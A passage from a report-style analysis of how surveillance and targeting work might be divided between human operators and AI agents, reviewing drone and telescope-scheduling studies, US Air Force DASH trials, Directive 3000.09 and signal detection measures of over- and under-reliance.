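| Choose the next look | Agent suggests the camera, operator chooses | Agent chooses the camera, operator approves | Agent chooses the camera, operator has ten seconds to object |
| Take the look | Operator points the camera | Agent points it once the operator approves | Agent points it after ten seconds |
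| Calculate the probability of a warship | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Label the contact on the shared map | Operator enters a label after seeing the agent's suggestion | Agent fills in "warship", operator confirms | Agent enters "warship", operator can change it |
| Decide whether to fly closer | Crew | Crew | Crew |

The schemes differ most when the operator is busy. If the operator spends a minute on the radio, an agent that needs approval leaves the camera idle, while one that acts unless stopped completes two looks that nobody has considered, waiting ten seconds before each. The better choice depends on whether a missed look or an unwanted one would do more harm.

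The division of work also depends on whether the operator can undo the agent's action. If the agent points the camera the wrong way, the operator can turn it back and lose only a few seconds. Once a warship has detected a radar pulse, the operator can't take it back. The operator can correct a wrong label on the map, but another ship's crew may already have acted on it. A sensible design for this patrol might therefore let the agent move the camera unless the operator stops it, but require approval for radar transmissions and identity labels.

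Debates about weapons use different names for similar schemes. The law and policy site Just Security roughly matches "human in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "human on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. These names describe control over a weapon's engagement of a target and give little indication of who chose the sensors or identified the target.

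### An experiment with four drones

Rebensky and colleagues compared versions of these schemes in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant watched video from four drones that flew themselves and photographed soldiers along their routes. Participants had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose the one route without enemies for a supply convoy.

Every participant flew four five-minute missions, one under each condition, in an order that varied between participants. In the "manual" condition, the drones found the targets but offered no labels. Under "advice", the screen showed a suggestion, for example that a drone "thinks" the target is an enemy. Under "consent", the agent had already selected a label in the menu and the participant had to confirm or change it. Under "veto", the agent filed the label itself, and the participant could review it afterwards. This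 condition corresponds to level 7 because there was no waiting period.

The researchers deliberately made the agent imperfect. In each mission the drones missed two of 26 targets, and in the conditions with labels they mislabelled two of the 24 they found. The researchers told participants to expect about 90 per cent reliability.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
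| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than under the other two conditions, with less workload and distress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. But participants corrected fewer of the agent's wrong labels as its level of automation rose. Under veto, they corrected the fewest and also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Route choices seem to have been better under advice and consent, although seven wrong choices in 164 missions are too few to rank the conditions.

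Results were better under consent than under advice, even though the agent provided the same information in both. The main differences were that, under consent, a label was already selected in a menu and the word "marked" replaced "thinks". Some of the improvement probably came from saving time. Some may also have come from participants accepting labels more readily, which helps when 92 per cent of the labels are right but would do harm with a less accurate agent.

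The human contribution was also modest. If the score counts all 26 targets, a participant who accepted all the agent's labels and found nothing else would have scored 85 per cent. Participants under veto averaged 88.5 per cent, about one more target per mission, so they made up for roughly one of the agent's four mistakes.

The experiment is a limited guide to military crews. The 41 participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had never flown a drone. Forty-nine people completed the study, but the researchers excluded two for limited English and six whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from the average. Those six may have included the people who relied on the agent far too much or too little, whom a designer would want to know about. Among the remaining 41, trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions.

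The four conditions also varied less than their names suggest, differing only in how the participant and the drones divided the labelling. In every condition, the drones chose their own flight paths and found most of the targets, while the participant chose the convoy's route. The results therefore support asking for confirmation of labels, as Rebensky and colleagues recommend for surveillance, but they do not show who should direct the sensors. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that advice might suit missile strikes better.

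### MACHINA and the telescope operators

MACHINA, a prototype that the US Space Force is developing, schedules a worldwide network of telescopes that track satellites and debris. Each telescope sees only a small part of the sky, and the number of objects in orbit keeps growing. As in radar scheduling, the software can only approximate the best plan.

*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a person's request into observations. An operator enters an objective, such as keeping track of a particular satellite, with a start time, an end time and a priority. The software breaks the objective into intents, which specify targets and constraints. It then generates collection requests from each intent, each pairing one target with one telescope. The scheduler fits the requests from all the objectives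 into a single plan, scores the plan with an adjustable reward function, and sends it to the telescopes. Other software can also enter objectives, so a person does not have to start the process.

On the patrol aircraft, the operator might write an objective such as finding out whether the northern contact is a warship. The agent would write an intent, such as identifying that contact within ten minutes without using the radar, and a collection request, such as pointing the camera along a certain bearing for 20 seconds. This division differs from the three schemes above because the operator controls the purpose of the looks and may never see a request for an individual look.

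To find out what operators wanted from the system, the researchers held hour-long interviews with eight people, according to the paper's text: three who test MACHINA for its developers, four from a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron that watches for threats to satellites, and one telescope operator. Their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. The paper's table lists only seven people, with three from the squadron, but the text also mentions a group interview with four squadron members, so the table probably omits one.

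The interviewees were willing to delegate a good deal to software. They wanted it to detect satellite manoeuvres, shorten the time needed for observations, and reach the same confidence with fewer of them. One complained that the current system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap", which is the same association problem the patrol crew has with ships in a narrow channel. They also wanted alerts for missed observations, but only for objects they had marked as critical, because misses are routine and the observation can often wait until the next opportunity.

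The operators did not want the software to set priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself", one said. The researchers explain that people may have information about political events or a change in the commander's intent that the software lacks. One operator also wanted final approval of each schedule before the telescopes carried it out, for much the same reason.

The telescope operators' willingness to delegate the rest depended on being able to see what the software was doing. They asked which objectives had produced a schedule, which telescopes were affected by weather or maintenance, and what operators at other sites had requested. One wanted a button that would play a tentative schedule forward, since many observations fail for reasons that users cannot see. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe a similar practice in the US Army, the "back brief", in which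 subordinates explain to their commander in detail how they plan to carry out an order. A preview would likewise let a telescope operator find a misunderstanding before the night's observations are lost.

These requests are reasonable, but they came from a handful of people interviewed about an unfinished system, and three of them already worked on testing it. The study did not measure whether the requested features led anyone to rely on MACHINA more appropriately, and the interviewees' views may not apply to a system whose mistakes could kill people.

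Operators who keep control of priorities also have less control over the schedule than it seems. An operator can give an objective top priority without knowing how heavily the reward function weights top priority against, say, the number of observations completed. The person who sets that weight can change the schedule as much as the operator can. As with the radar agents' setting β, operators would need to see how many observations they would lose with each choice.

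### Dividing the work by goals and means

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed division along these lines, based on an existing framework with six levels of control. The levels run from physical actions to interpreting the whole situation, so they measure something different from Sheridan and Verplank's levels. The agent would carry out physical actions, such as switching on a sensor, and standard procedures, while people supervised and dealt with exceptions. People and the agent would share adjustments within limits set by a person. People would decide on trade-offs between values, set the goals, and define what kind of situation they were in.

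For the patrol, the agent could turn the camera and run a standard search without asking, and could propose extending a look from 20 to 30 seconds. The crew would decide whether getting an answer justified a radar transmission, and whether three ships sailing together were a convoy or just happened to be near each other.

The top level is the least convincing part. Paul and colleagues reserve the interpretation of the situation for people, but they also want the agent to fuse the sensor data into the operational picture, so people's interpretation depends on the agent's work. If the fusion software has assigned a military radar's signal to the wrong one of those three ships, the crew will interpret a false picture.

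They also report a pilot study in a flight simulator, where the division of work could change during the mission. Participants flew a fighter with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended taking over and waited for them to accept. Average performance was 64 per cent unassisted, 81 per cent with the autopilot and 89 per cent with the AI, while missed strikes fell from 33 to 12.5 to 8.3 per cent. The paper does not give the number of participants. It lists the flights as unassisted, autopilot and AI, then repeats that sequence, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The AI helped with flying the aircraft, not with identifying targets, so the result is only distantly relevant to fusion.

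### Responsibility for data, conclusions and actions

Dividing the work also divides responsibility, and in the patrol example three kinds are easy to confuse. Somebody is responsible for the source data, including the emitter library, sensor alignment and the image classifier's training examples. Somebody else is responsible for concluding that the contact is a warship. A third person may be responsible for what happens next, such as flying closer or passing the position to a ship that can attack.

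The data, the operator's check and the commander's decision can each be at fault when the other two are reasonable. If a library entry is out of date, an operator may reasonably accept a 94 per cent score, and a commander may reasonably act on the operator's report. If the data are sound, the operator may still confirm "warship" without looking at a picture that shows containers. Even if the 94 per cent is correct, the commander must still decide whether a 6 per cent chance of hitting a civilian ship is acceptable. When a strike goes wrong, as in the dispute over blame for Minab in Iran, it matters which of these failures occurred.

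US rules are clearest about the use of force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The interface must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs.

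The directive does not choose between the three schemes. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that no single level of human judgement fits every case. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able, in practice, to understand, intervene in and override a system. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks argues that the term "loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, and that human judgement lies in the decision to authorise force, before the weapon is deployed. The directive's wording gives some support to each reading. It requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it also permits weapons that select targets themselves. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials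 before development and again before use.

The directive gives the military departments the main practical duties for source data. They must test the systems realistically and set up monitoring that shows when a change in a system or its surroundings calls for new tests. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit the data sources. These duties would seem to cover an out-of-date emitter library in a weapon system.

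The directive's policy section does not make any particular person answerable for identifying a target. It also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If the patrol aircraft is unarmed, its fusion agent is outside the directive, even if another ship fires a missile because of what the agent reported. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software of the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring such an agent under the rules.

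The directive's 2023 wording may not last, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern civil liberties, censorship and unlawful surveillance, not mistaken identity. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also endorsed a draft law that would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That wording covers the action taken and does not mention mistaken identity either.

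NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for clear human responsibility but do not specify whether it lies with the analyst, the operator or the commander. Allies also have their own formulas, and The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, lists three in use among Australia's coalition partners. A crew that passes a track to an allied ship may therefore work under different rules from the people who act on it.

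Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), the US standard for intelligence analysts, asks them to explain how likely a judgement is to be true and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for it. The standard was designed for written assessments, not tracks that change every few seconds, but the distinction would be useful on a patrol aircraft. An analyst who followed it would have to say whether the patrol's 25 per cent came from a rough radar estimate alone or from strong but conflicting evidence.

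Having rules does not ensure that projects follow them, either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The survey was done by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a department would discover through monitoring that a classifier had stopped working well, so not knowing who will do it leaves responsibility for the data partly unassigned.

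### Why a human check has to be independent

Under any of these rules, a person may end up confirming the agent's conclusion. Madison and colleagues, most of whom work for the US Army, set out two premises of what the literature calls meaningful human control. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button in response to a computer's indications, without understanding the situation, is not exercising an acceptable form of control.

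A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the check matters. If an agent is wrong in a fraction e of cases and a reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors, the fraction of cases that remain wrong is:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose the agent is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A reviewer with separate evidence might catch 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 2 per cent of cases wrong. A reviewer who sees only the agent's evidence might catch 20 per cent, leaving 8 per cent wrong. At the 1,500 targets a day that Pickler's unit plans for, these invented rates would mean 30 wrong identifications a day with the first reviewer and 120 with the second, even though both arrangements put a person in the loop.

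A second reviewer does not necessarily help. If both reviewers see the same score and emitter match, they may well miss the same errors, and the error rate stays near 8 per cent. If the second reviewer had further evidence of a different kind and also caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors, the rate would fall from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the first reviewer, the one with separate evidence, wrongly overturned 3 per cent of the agent's correct answers, that would add 2.7 percentage points of error, bringing the total to 4.7 per cent. This is still better than 8 per cent, but more than double the original 2 per cent.

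On the patrol aircraft, an operator who confirms "warship" because the emitter match and the image classifier agree may not be checking anything, since the classifier may have used the emitter label. Looking at the picture before seeing either label would be a more independent check, but it would not catch every error. If the agent had assigned the emission to the wrong ship and pointed the camera at that ship, the operator could identify it correctly and still be wrong about which ship had been transmitting. To catch that mistake, the operator would have to compare the signal's bearing with the positions of all nearby contacts.

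Such checks take time that a crew with eleven contacts may not have, but the crew could check only some of the contacts. With the same invented numbers, an independent check of a random quarter of the cases would leave 2 per cent of that quarter wrong and 10 per cent of the rest, or 8 per cent overall. That is no worse than having somebody glance at the agent's evidence in every case. The crew could do better by choosing which contacts to check, starting with any that it is about to approach or report as a target.

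## Do operators perform better with an agent than without one?

Having an operator check an agent's work is worthwhile if the operator corrects more mistakes than they introduce. To test this, researchers need to compare the operator alone, the agent alone and the two together on the same cases, and score each for accuracy, time and workload. Most studies leave out at least one of these three conditions.

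An invented example shows why all three matter. An operator and an agent, each working alone, label the same 100 contacts as warships or cargo vessels. The operator gets 80 right and the agent gets 90.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 74 | 6 |
| Operator wrong | 16 | 4 |

The operator and the agent disagree about 22 contacts. If they settled every disagreement correctly, they would get 96 contacts right, since nothing would alert them to the four that both mislabelled. They would settle 16 of the 22 correctly by always deferring to the agent, so they have to settle at least 17 correctly to do better than the agent alone. An operator who sided with the agent in a random three-quarters of the disagreements would settle 13 or 14 correctly, for a total of 87 or 88. A study that tested only the operator, with and without the agent, would correctly report an improvement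 of seven or eight contacts, but it would not show that the agent alone would have done better than the team.

The useful comparison for time is between operators with the agent and operators without it, because a person who reads the agent's answer before acting will almost always be slower than the agent alone.

Testing operators on the same cases with and without an agent is difficult, because they will remember a ship they have already identified. Researchers usually give them different cases of similar difficulty and vary the order of the conditions, so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

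### A surveillance operator with an automated pilot

Experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology come closest to the patrol example. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people, aged 23 on average, in a simulated aircraft cabin and asked them to find armed enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo ships. The participants classified the ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft, which took damage whenever it came within range of an enemy ship's weapons.

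The researchers compared two versions of the pilot. One flew a fixed search pattern and left the participant to steer around enemy ships. The other also avoided the ships' weapons by itself, using a control barrier function. For each ship, the software calculates

h = d² − D²

where d is the distance to the ship and D is the range of its weapons, so h is positive as long as the aircraft is out of range. In a simple version, the software then requires that

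dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant. The closer the aircraft gets to the weapons' range, the more slowly it may approach. For example, if D is 20 kilometres and α is 1 per minute, the aircraft may approach at up to 4.5 kilometres per minute from 25 kilometres away, about 1 kilometre per minute from 21 kilometres, and not at all from 20. The software picks the command closest to the planned one that meets this requirement for every ship.

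The avoiding pilot reduced damage, mainly when there were many fast-moving ships, but missions took longer. It also did better on a combined score that gave damage and time equal weight, and results varied less between participants. A real crew would presumably care much more about missiles than about a longer flight, so the equal weighting may understate the benefit. When several ships' weapon ranges overlapped, sometimes no command met every requirement, and the aircraft flew into range without warning unless the participant took over.

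Participants knew less about their surroundings when the avoiding pilot was flying, at least in the busy missions. The researchers asked one question about the scene after each mission, and in the busy missions 70.3 per cent of participants passed with the fixed-pattern pilot and 44.4 per cent with the avoiding one. Handing over the navigation may have reduced their awareness, but the questions also seem to have differed, and the one for the avoiding pilot may have been harder. The paper's example for the fixed-pattern pilot is how many red targets appeared, while its example for the avoiding pilot is which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships.

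*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, adds two more pilots. One treated the participant's steering commands as requests and sometimes refused them without explanation. The other could suggest a better search pattern for the participant to accept or reject. The researchers analysed data from 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flight experience. Each participant flew all four versions twice, once with 10 ships moving at 5 knots and once with 20 ships moving at 15 knots.

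Busier missions raised workload and damage and lowered awareness of the scene. The choice of pilot made less difference. Participants' heart rate variability did not differ significantly between the four pilots, nor did their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Frustration did differ, and it was highest with the pilot that refused requests. In the busy missions, awareness was highest with the pilot that suggested search patterns, perhaps because participants had to look at the map to judge each suggestion. Participants' trust in the pilot was not significantly related to their damage or mission time, although 27 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

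The two papers probably describe largely the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Twenty-seven people flying eight missions each makes 216 trials, which matches a statistical test in the paper on safe collaboration. That paper's pass rates of 70.3 and 44.4 per cent also correspond to 19 and 12 people out of 27.

That evidence has little to do with identification. Agbeyibor and colleagues measured success by damage and time, not by how many ships the participants classified correctly. Every condition paired a participant with an automated pilot, so neither was tested alone. The avoiding pilot also received the exact position and weapon range of every ship, whereas the crew of the patrol aircraft is trying to find out whether the contact has missiles at all.

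### Advice for an operator with six drones

An agent can also help by telling the operator what to do next. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent in a simulated search for missing people, with one operator supervising six drones over a town. A neural network examined the drones' pictures, and the operator approved or rejected each suspected find.

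The operator also managed the sensors by setting each drone's height and speed and two confidence thresholds. If the network's confidence exceeded the higher threshold, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. If it exceeded only the lower one, the drone took a closer look and sent an alert that the operator could ignore. Low thresholds miss fewer people but produce more alerts than one person can handle.

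The agent displayed up to three recommended actions, such as changing a threshold or handling a particular alert. To train it, the researchers recorded people doing the task unaided, altered some of the recorded actions, and simulated what would have happened. This produced about 1,000 artificial missions, from which a model learned to predict how useful each action would be in the long run.

Forty people took part, in two batches. The first batch supplied the training data. Those in the second batch completed two 20-minute missions with the agent and two without, and half started with the agent. The paper does not state the size of the second batch, but it mentions ten unaided runs of one mission, which suggests about 20 people.

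With the agent's advice, participants found 20 per cent more targets and scanned 26.2 per cent more of the area. The evidence for the first result is fairly weak, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The evidence for the increase in area scanned is much stronger (p = 0.002). The main score counted targets found, so it does not show whether participants also approved more false targets.

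Workload was almost the same, at 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without. The study is too small to rule out that the agent adds workload, but scanning a quarter more of the area for roughly the same effort is a good result.

Much of the benefit may have come from reminding people to adjust the sensors. Participants changed the search settings 2.25 times per mission without the agent and 6.75 times with it. Of those 6.75 changes, 4.25 followed the agent's advice, so participants made about as many changes on their own initiative as they did without it. Better default settings or a reminder every few minutes might have achieved part of the improvement, but Barr and colleagues did not test either. They also did not run the drones with the agent applying its own advice, so the experiment did not measure what the operator contributed.

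### The Air Force's battle-management trials

The most widely reported figures come from a series of US Air Force trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, then test them in a simulated conflict. Most of the published numbers come from Air Force announcements written by Deb Henley of its public affairs staff.

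| Trial | Task | People without the software | With the software, or software alone | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions against an object | Baseline | Team decides seven times faster | Software's errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | Software produces 10 options in about 8 seconds | Software's accuracy "on par" with people's |
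| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build complete plans | About 19 minutes | Software takes under a minute | People 48% valid, best software 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Team completes five or six in the same time | No figure |

DASH 1 is the only one of the four for which the Air Force has published an average decision time for people working with the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) also reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did. But the error figure covers only the software's answers, so it does not show whether the officers caught any mistakes. The officers always worked without the software first and then with it, on similar scenarios, so practice could explain some of the sevenfold difference, though probably not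 all of it.

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports that in DASH 2 the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The table's figures for that trial come from Major General Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated from the same numbers that the software produced options 400 times as fast.

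Claude was less positive about accuracy than the official account. He said that not all of the software's options were completely viable, and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Subtle errors are harder for a team to catch, because an officer can reject an absurd plan at a glance but has to think about details such as cloud cover to reject a plausible one. According to the official account, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. These figures apparently refer to a single product, but they imply that about three in ten of its recommendations were invalid during the trial.

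The number of options is not clearly an advantage either. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as the human teams took to write their own three options. The software would have to rank its solutions well, and the officer would depend on that ranking.

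The most striking accuracy figures come from DASH 3, in which 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). This compares the best of seven teams' software with typical human performance, and Henley's announcement does not give an average for the seven. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more cautiously that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. The best product's score is still relevant because the Air Force can buy that product, but coming first among seven in one trial probably took some luck, and the product may do less well in the next.

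The trial also did not fully test the weakness that Claude had described. Its simulation could not model weather properly, so staff manually announced weather effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Responding to these announcements is much easier than working out which sensor can see through the current cloud cover.

DASH 3 has no published score for people and software working together, although that was the purpose of the trial. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. Any edits officers made might have improved the plans or made them worse. People who write valid plans only half the time may still be good at spotting a bad one, since judging a plan is a different task from producing one in 19 minutes. But only 3 per cent of the best software's plans needed correcting, so officers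 would have made the result worse if they spoiled more than a few of the good ones.

MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, linked the three earlier tasks so that each company's software passed its output to the next. In principle, this can compound errors. If each of three steps were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right 73 per cent of the time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) gives only one performance figure, a captain's estimate that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. By then his team had a week's more practice, and developers had been changing the software in response to the operators' comments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the director of the trials said that data analysis was "ongoing" but that early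 trends pointed to faster decisions.

These announcements give the number of software teams (five in DASH 1 and seven in each of the others), but not the number of operators or how the evaluators decided that an option was valid. The nearest thing to a definition is from DASH 1, where valid solutions were "Battle Effects", recommendations that meet constraints such as the rules of engagement and the time available. People and software made similar numbers of errors in DASH 2 but very different numbers in DASH 3. The tasks were different, but without a common definition of a valid option, nobody can tell whether different scoring also contributed.

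The trials' organisers have also been collecting workload data, but the announcements about DASH 2 and DASH 3 do not report it. Air Force researchers were analysing more workload data at another trial in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026).

DASH and MASH tested decisions that use the fused picture, not the work of producing it, so better data would still not settle the question for sensor work. The task in DASH 2 was to find the best weapon against an already identified target. If the patrol's fusion software mislabelled a cargo vessel as a warship, a tool of this kind could still produce ten valid attack plans in eight seconds.

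### AI-aided identification on the F-35

A test on the F-35 fighter is closer to the patrol's problem. Pilots usually fight beyond visual range, so they have to use their sensors to tell friend from foe. In February 2026, Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* reported that the aircraft had used AI to help with this. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said the software could lead to faster and better decisions.

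Semafor's report shows that the software has flown, but provides no evidence that pilots identified anything more accurately with it. It gives no figures for accuracy, false identifications or the number of targets, and does not compare pilots with and without the software. It does mention the shortage of training data on unfriendly countries' aircraft.

### Has any team beaten its better member?

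None of these studies ran the full comparison. The table shows which parts of it each study measured. It also includes two experiments from earlier sections: the Brazilian test of image analysts against a language model, and the four-drone labelling experiment by Rebensky and colleagues.

| Study | Operator alone | Agent alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | No | No | Damage, time and workload |
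| Barr and colleagues | Without the advising agent | No | Targets found, area scanned and workload |
| DASH 1 | Time and errors | Errors | Time |
| DASH 3 | Time and validity | Time and validity | No figure |
| Dantas and colleagues | Time and accuracy | Time and accuracy | No |
| Rebensky and colleagues | Partly | Can be calculated | Accuracy and workload |

The evidence is strongest for faster work. Poor trial design is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 16 minutes and eight seconds. However, the largest of these figures measure how quickly software produces options, which an officer still has to read. The sevenfold improvement in DASH 1 is a better guide to what a team might gain, but it comes from one trial with an unknown number of people.

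The evidence that an agent makes operators more accurate is weaker. Barr's participants found more targets with advice, although the result is statistically uncertain. DASH 3 reports that the best software did much better than people, but this doesn't show that people and software do better as a team.

The four-drone experiment comes closest to showing that an operator and an agent do better together than either does alone. If the score counts every target, including those the drones missed, accepting all the agent's labels would have scored about 85 per cent. Participants scored 84.3 per cent when they labelled the targets themselves and 89.1 per cent when they confirmed or changed the agent's labels, an advantage of about one target per mission over either the participants or the agent alone.

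This result is encouraging, but the margin is small and rests partly on a calculation. Rebensky and colleagues did not compare the team with the agent alone, and drones still found most of the targets for the unaided participants. The participants were also looking at video of soldiers, where a person can often see that a label is wrong. That would be much harder for an operator with only a radar echo and an emitter match.

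Researchers could often make the missing comparison, between the team and the agent alone, with little extra work. In a labelling experiment, they already have the agent's answers and the correct ones, so they only have to score the agent's answers on their own. For an advising agent like Barr's, they could have the software follow its own advice in the same simulated missions and approve any find above a set confidence. If it did as well as the teams, the operators would not have been adding accuracy, though there might be other reasons to keep them.

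## When do operators rely on the agent too much or too little?

An operator improves on an agent only by accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether the operator is doing this. Suppose the agent labels 100 contacts as warships or cargo vessels and gets 90 right, and the operator accepts 90 of the labels. The operator may have rejected all ten wrong labels, or may have accepted all ten and rejected ten correct ones, which would leave 20 contacts mislabeled.

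### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Researchers can tell these cases apart with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and which psychologists now use for many yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of the agent's right advice that the operator accepts, and F the share of its wrong advice that the operator accepts. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

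z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and is 0 for an operator who accepts both equally often. Bias measures the operator's general leaning, negative towards accepting advice and positive towards rejecting it.

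The table compares three invented operators who work with the same agent, which labels 90 of every 100 contacts correctly. Each contact has only two possible identities, so an operator who rejects a wrong label ends up with the right one.

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Bias | Final mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.95 | 10.5 |
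| Sceptical | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | +0.95 | 54.5 |
| Discerning | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | −0.40 | 6.5 |

The trusting and the sceptical operator are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and differ only in their bias towards accepting or rejecting it. The sceptical operator catches nearly all the agent's mistakes but rejects so much good advice that more than half the contacts end up wrong.

Accepting everything would produce 10 mistakes, slightly fewer than the trusting operator makes. It may seem to follow that the trusting operator should accept less, but the opposite is true if all mistakes are equally serious. The best bias is

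c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the ratio of wrong to right advice, multiplied by the cost of accepting wrong advice relative to the cost of rejecting right advice. With equal costs, β is 1/9 and the best bias for the trusting operator is about −1.6, even further towards acceptance. That would reduce the mistakes only to about nine. The trusting operator accepts too much only if accepting a wrong label costs more than about 2.4 times as much as rejecting a right one. On the patrol it may well do, if the wrong label says "cargo vessel" and the ship has missiles.

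An instruction to be more sceptical changes only the bias. To increase sensitivity, the operator needs better evidence or more skill at using it.

### When most alarms are false

Signal detection theory also describes the agent. Suppose an aid raises an alarm for 90 per cent of hostile ships and for 10 per cent of all other ships, and 5 per cent of contacts are hostile. Out of 1,000 contacts:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
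|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32 per cent) are right, but the aid is correct about 90 per cent of all contacts, so a manufacturer could fairly advertise it as 90 per cent reliable. A crew that took this to mean that nine in ten alarms were real would rely on the alarms far too much. An operator who looked at each ship and dismissed two in three alarms would be doing the job properly, although the low acceptance rate would look like underreliance.

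When the aid raises no alarm, it is right 99.4 per cent of the time, so the operator has good reason to treat its alarms and its silence differently. A single reliability figure does not separate the two. It also makes useless aids look reliable, since one that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 95 per cent of these contacts.

Engineers can raise the threshold so that a larger share of alarms are true. For this aid, β is the ratio of other ships to hostile ones, 19, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. Hit and correct-rejection rates of 90 per cent are therefore best only if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. On the usual assumption that the evidence for both kinds of ship follows normal curves of equal width, if the two errors are equally harmful, the best threshold gives a hit rate of about 55 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about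 0.8 per cent. About 79 per cent of alarms would then be true, but the aid would miss 22 of the 50 hostile ships.

### Combat identification and the 70 per cent threshold

Researchers first studied overreliance and underreliance mainly in aviation and industrial process control. Later experiments examined combat identification, where a mistake can lead soldiers to fire on their own side. In one kind of system, a gunner's device signals a vehicle, and a transponder replies if the vehicle is friendly. A reply is strong evidence that the vehicle is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because it may be civilian or have a broken transponder.

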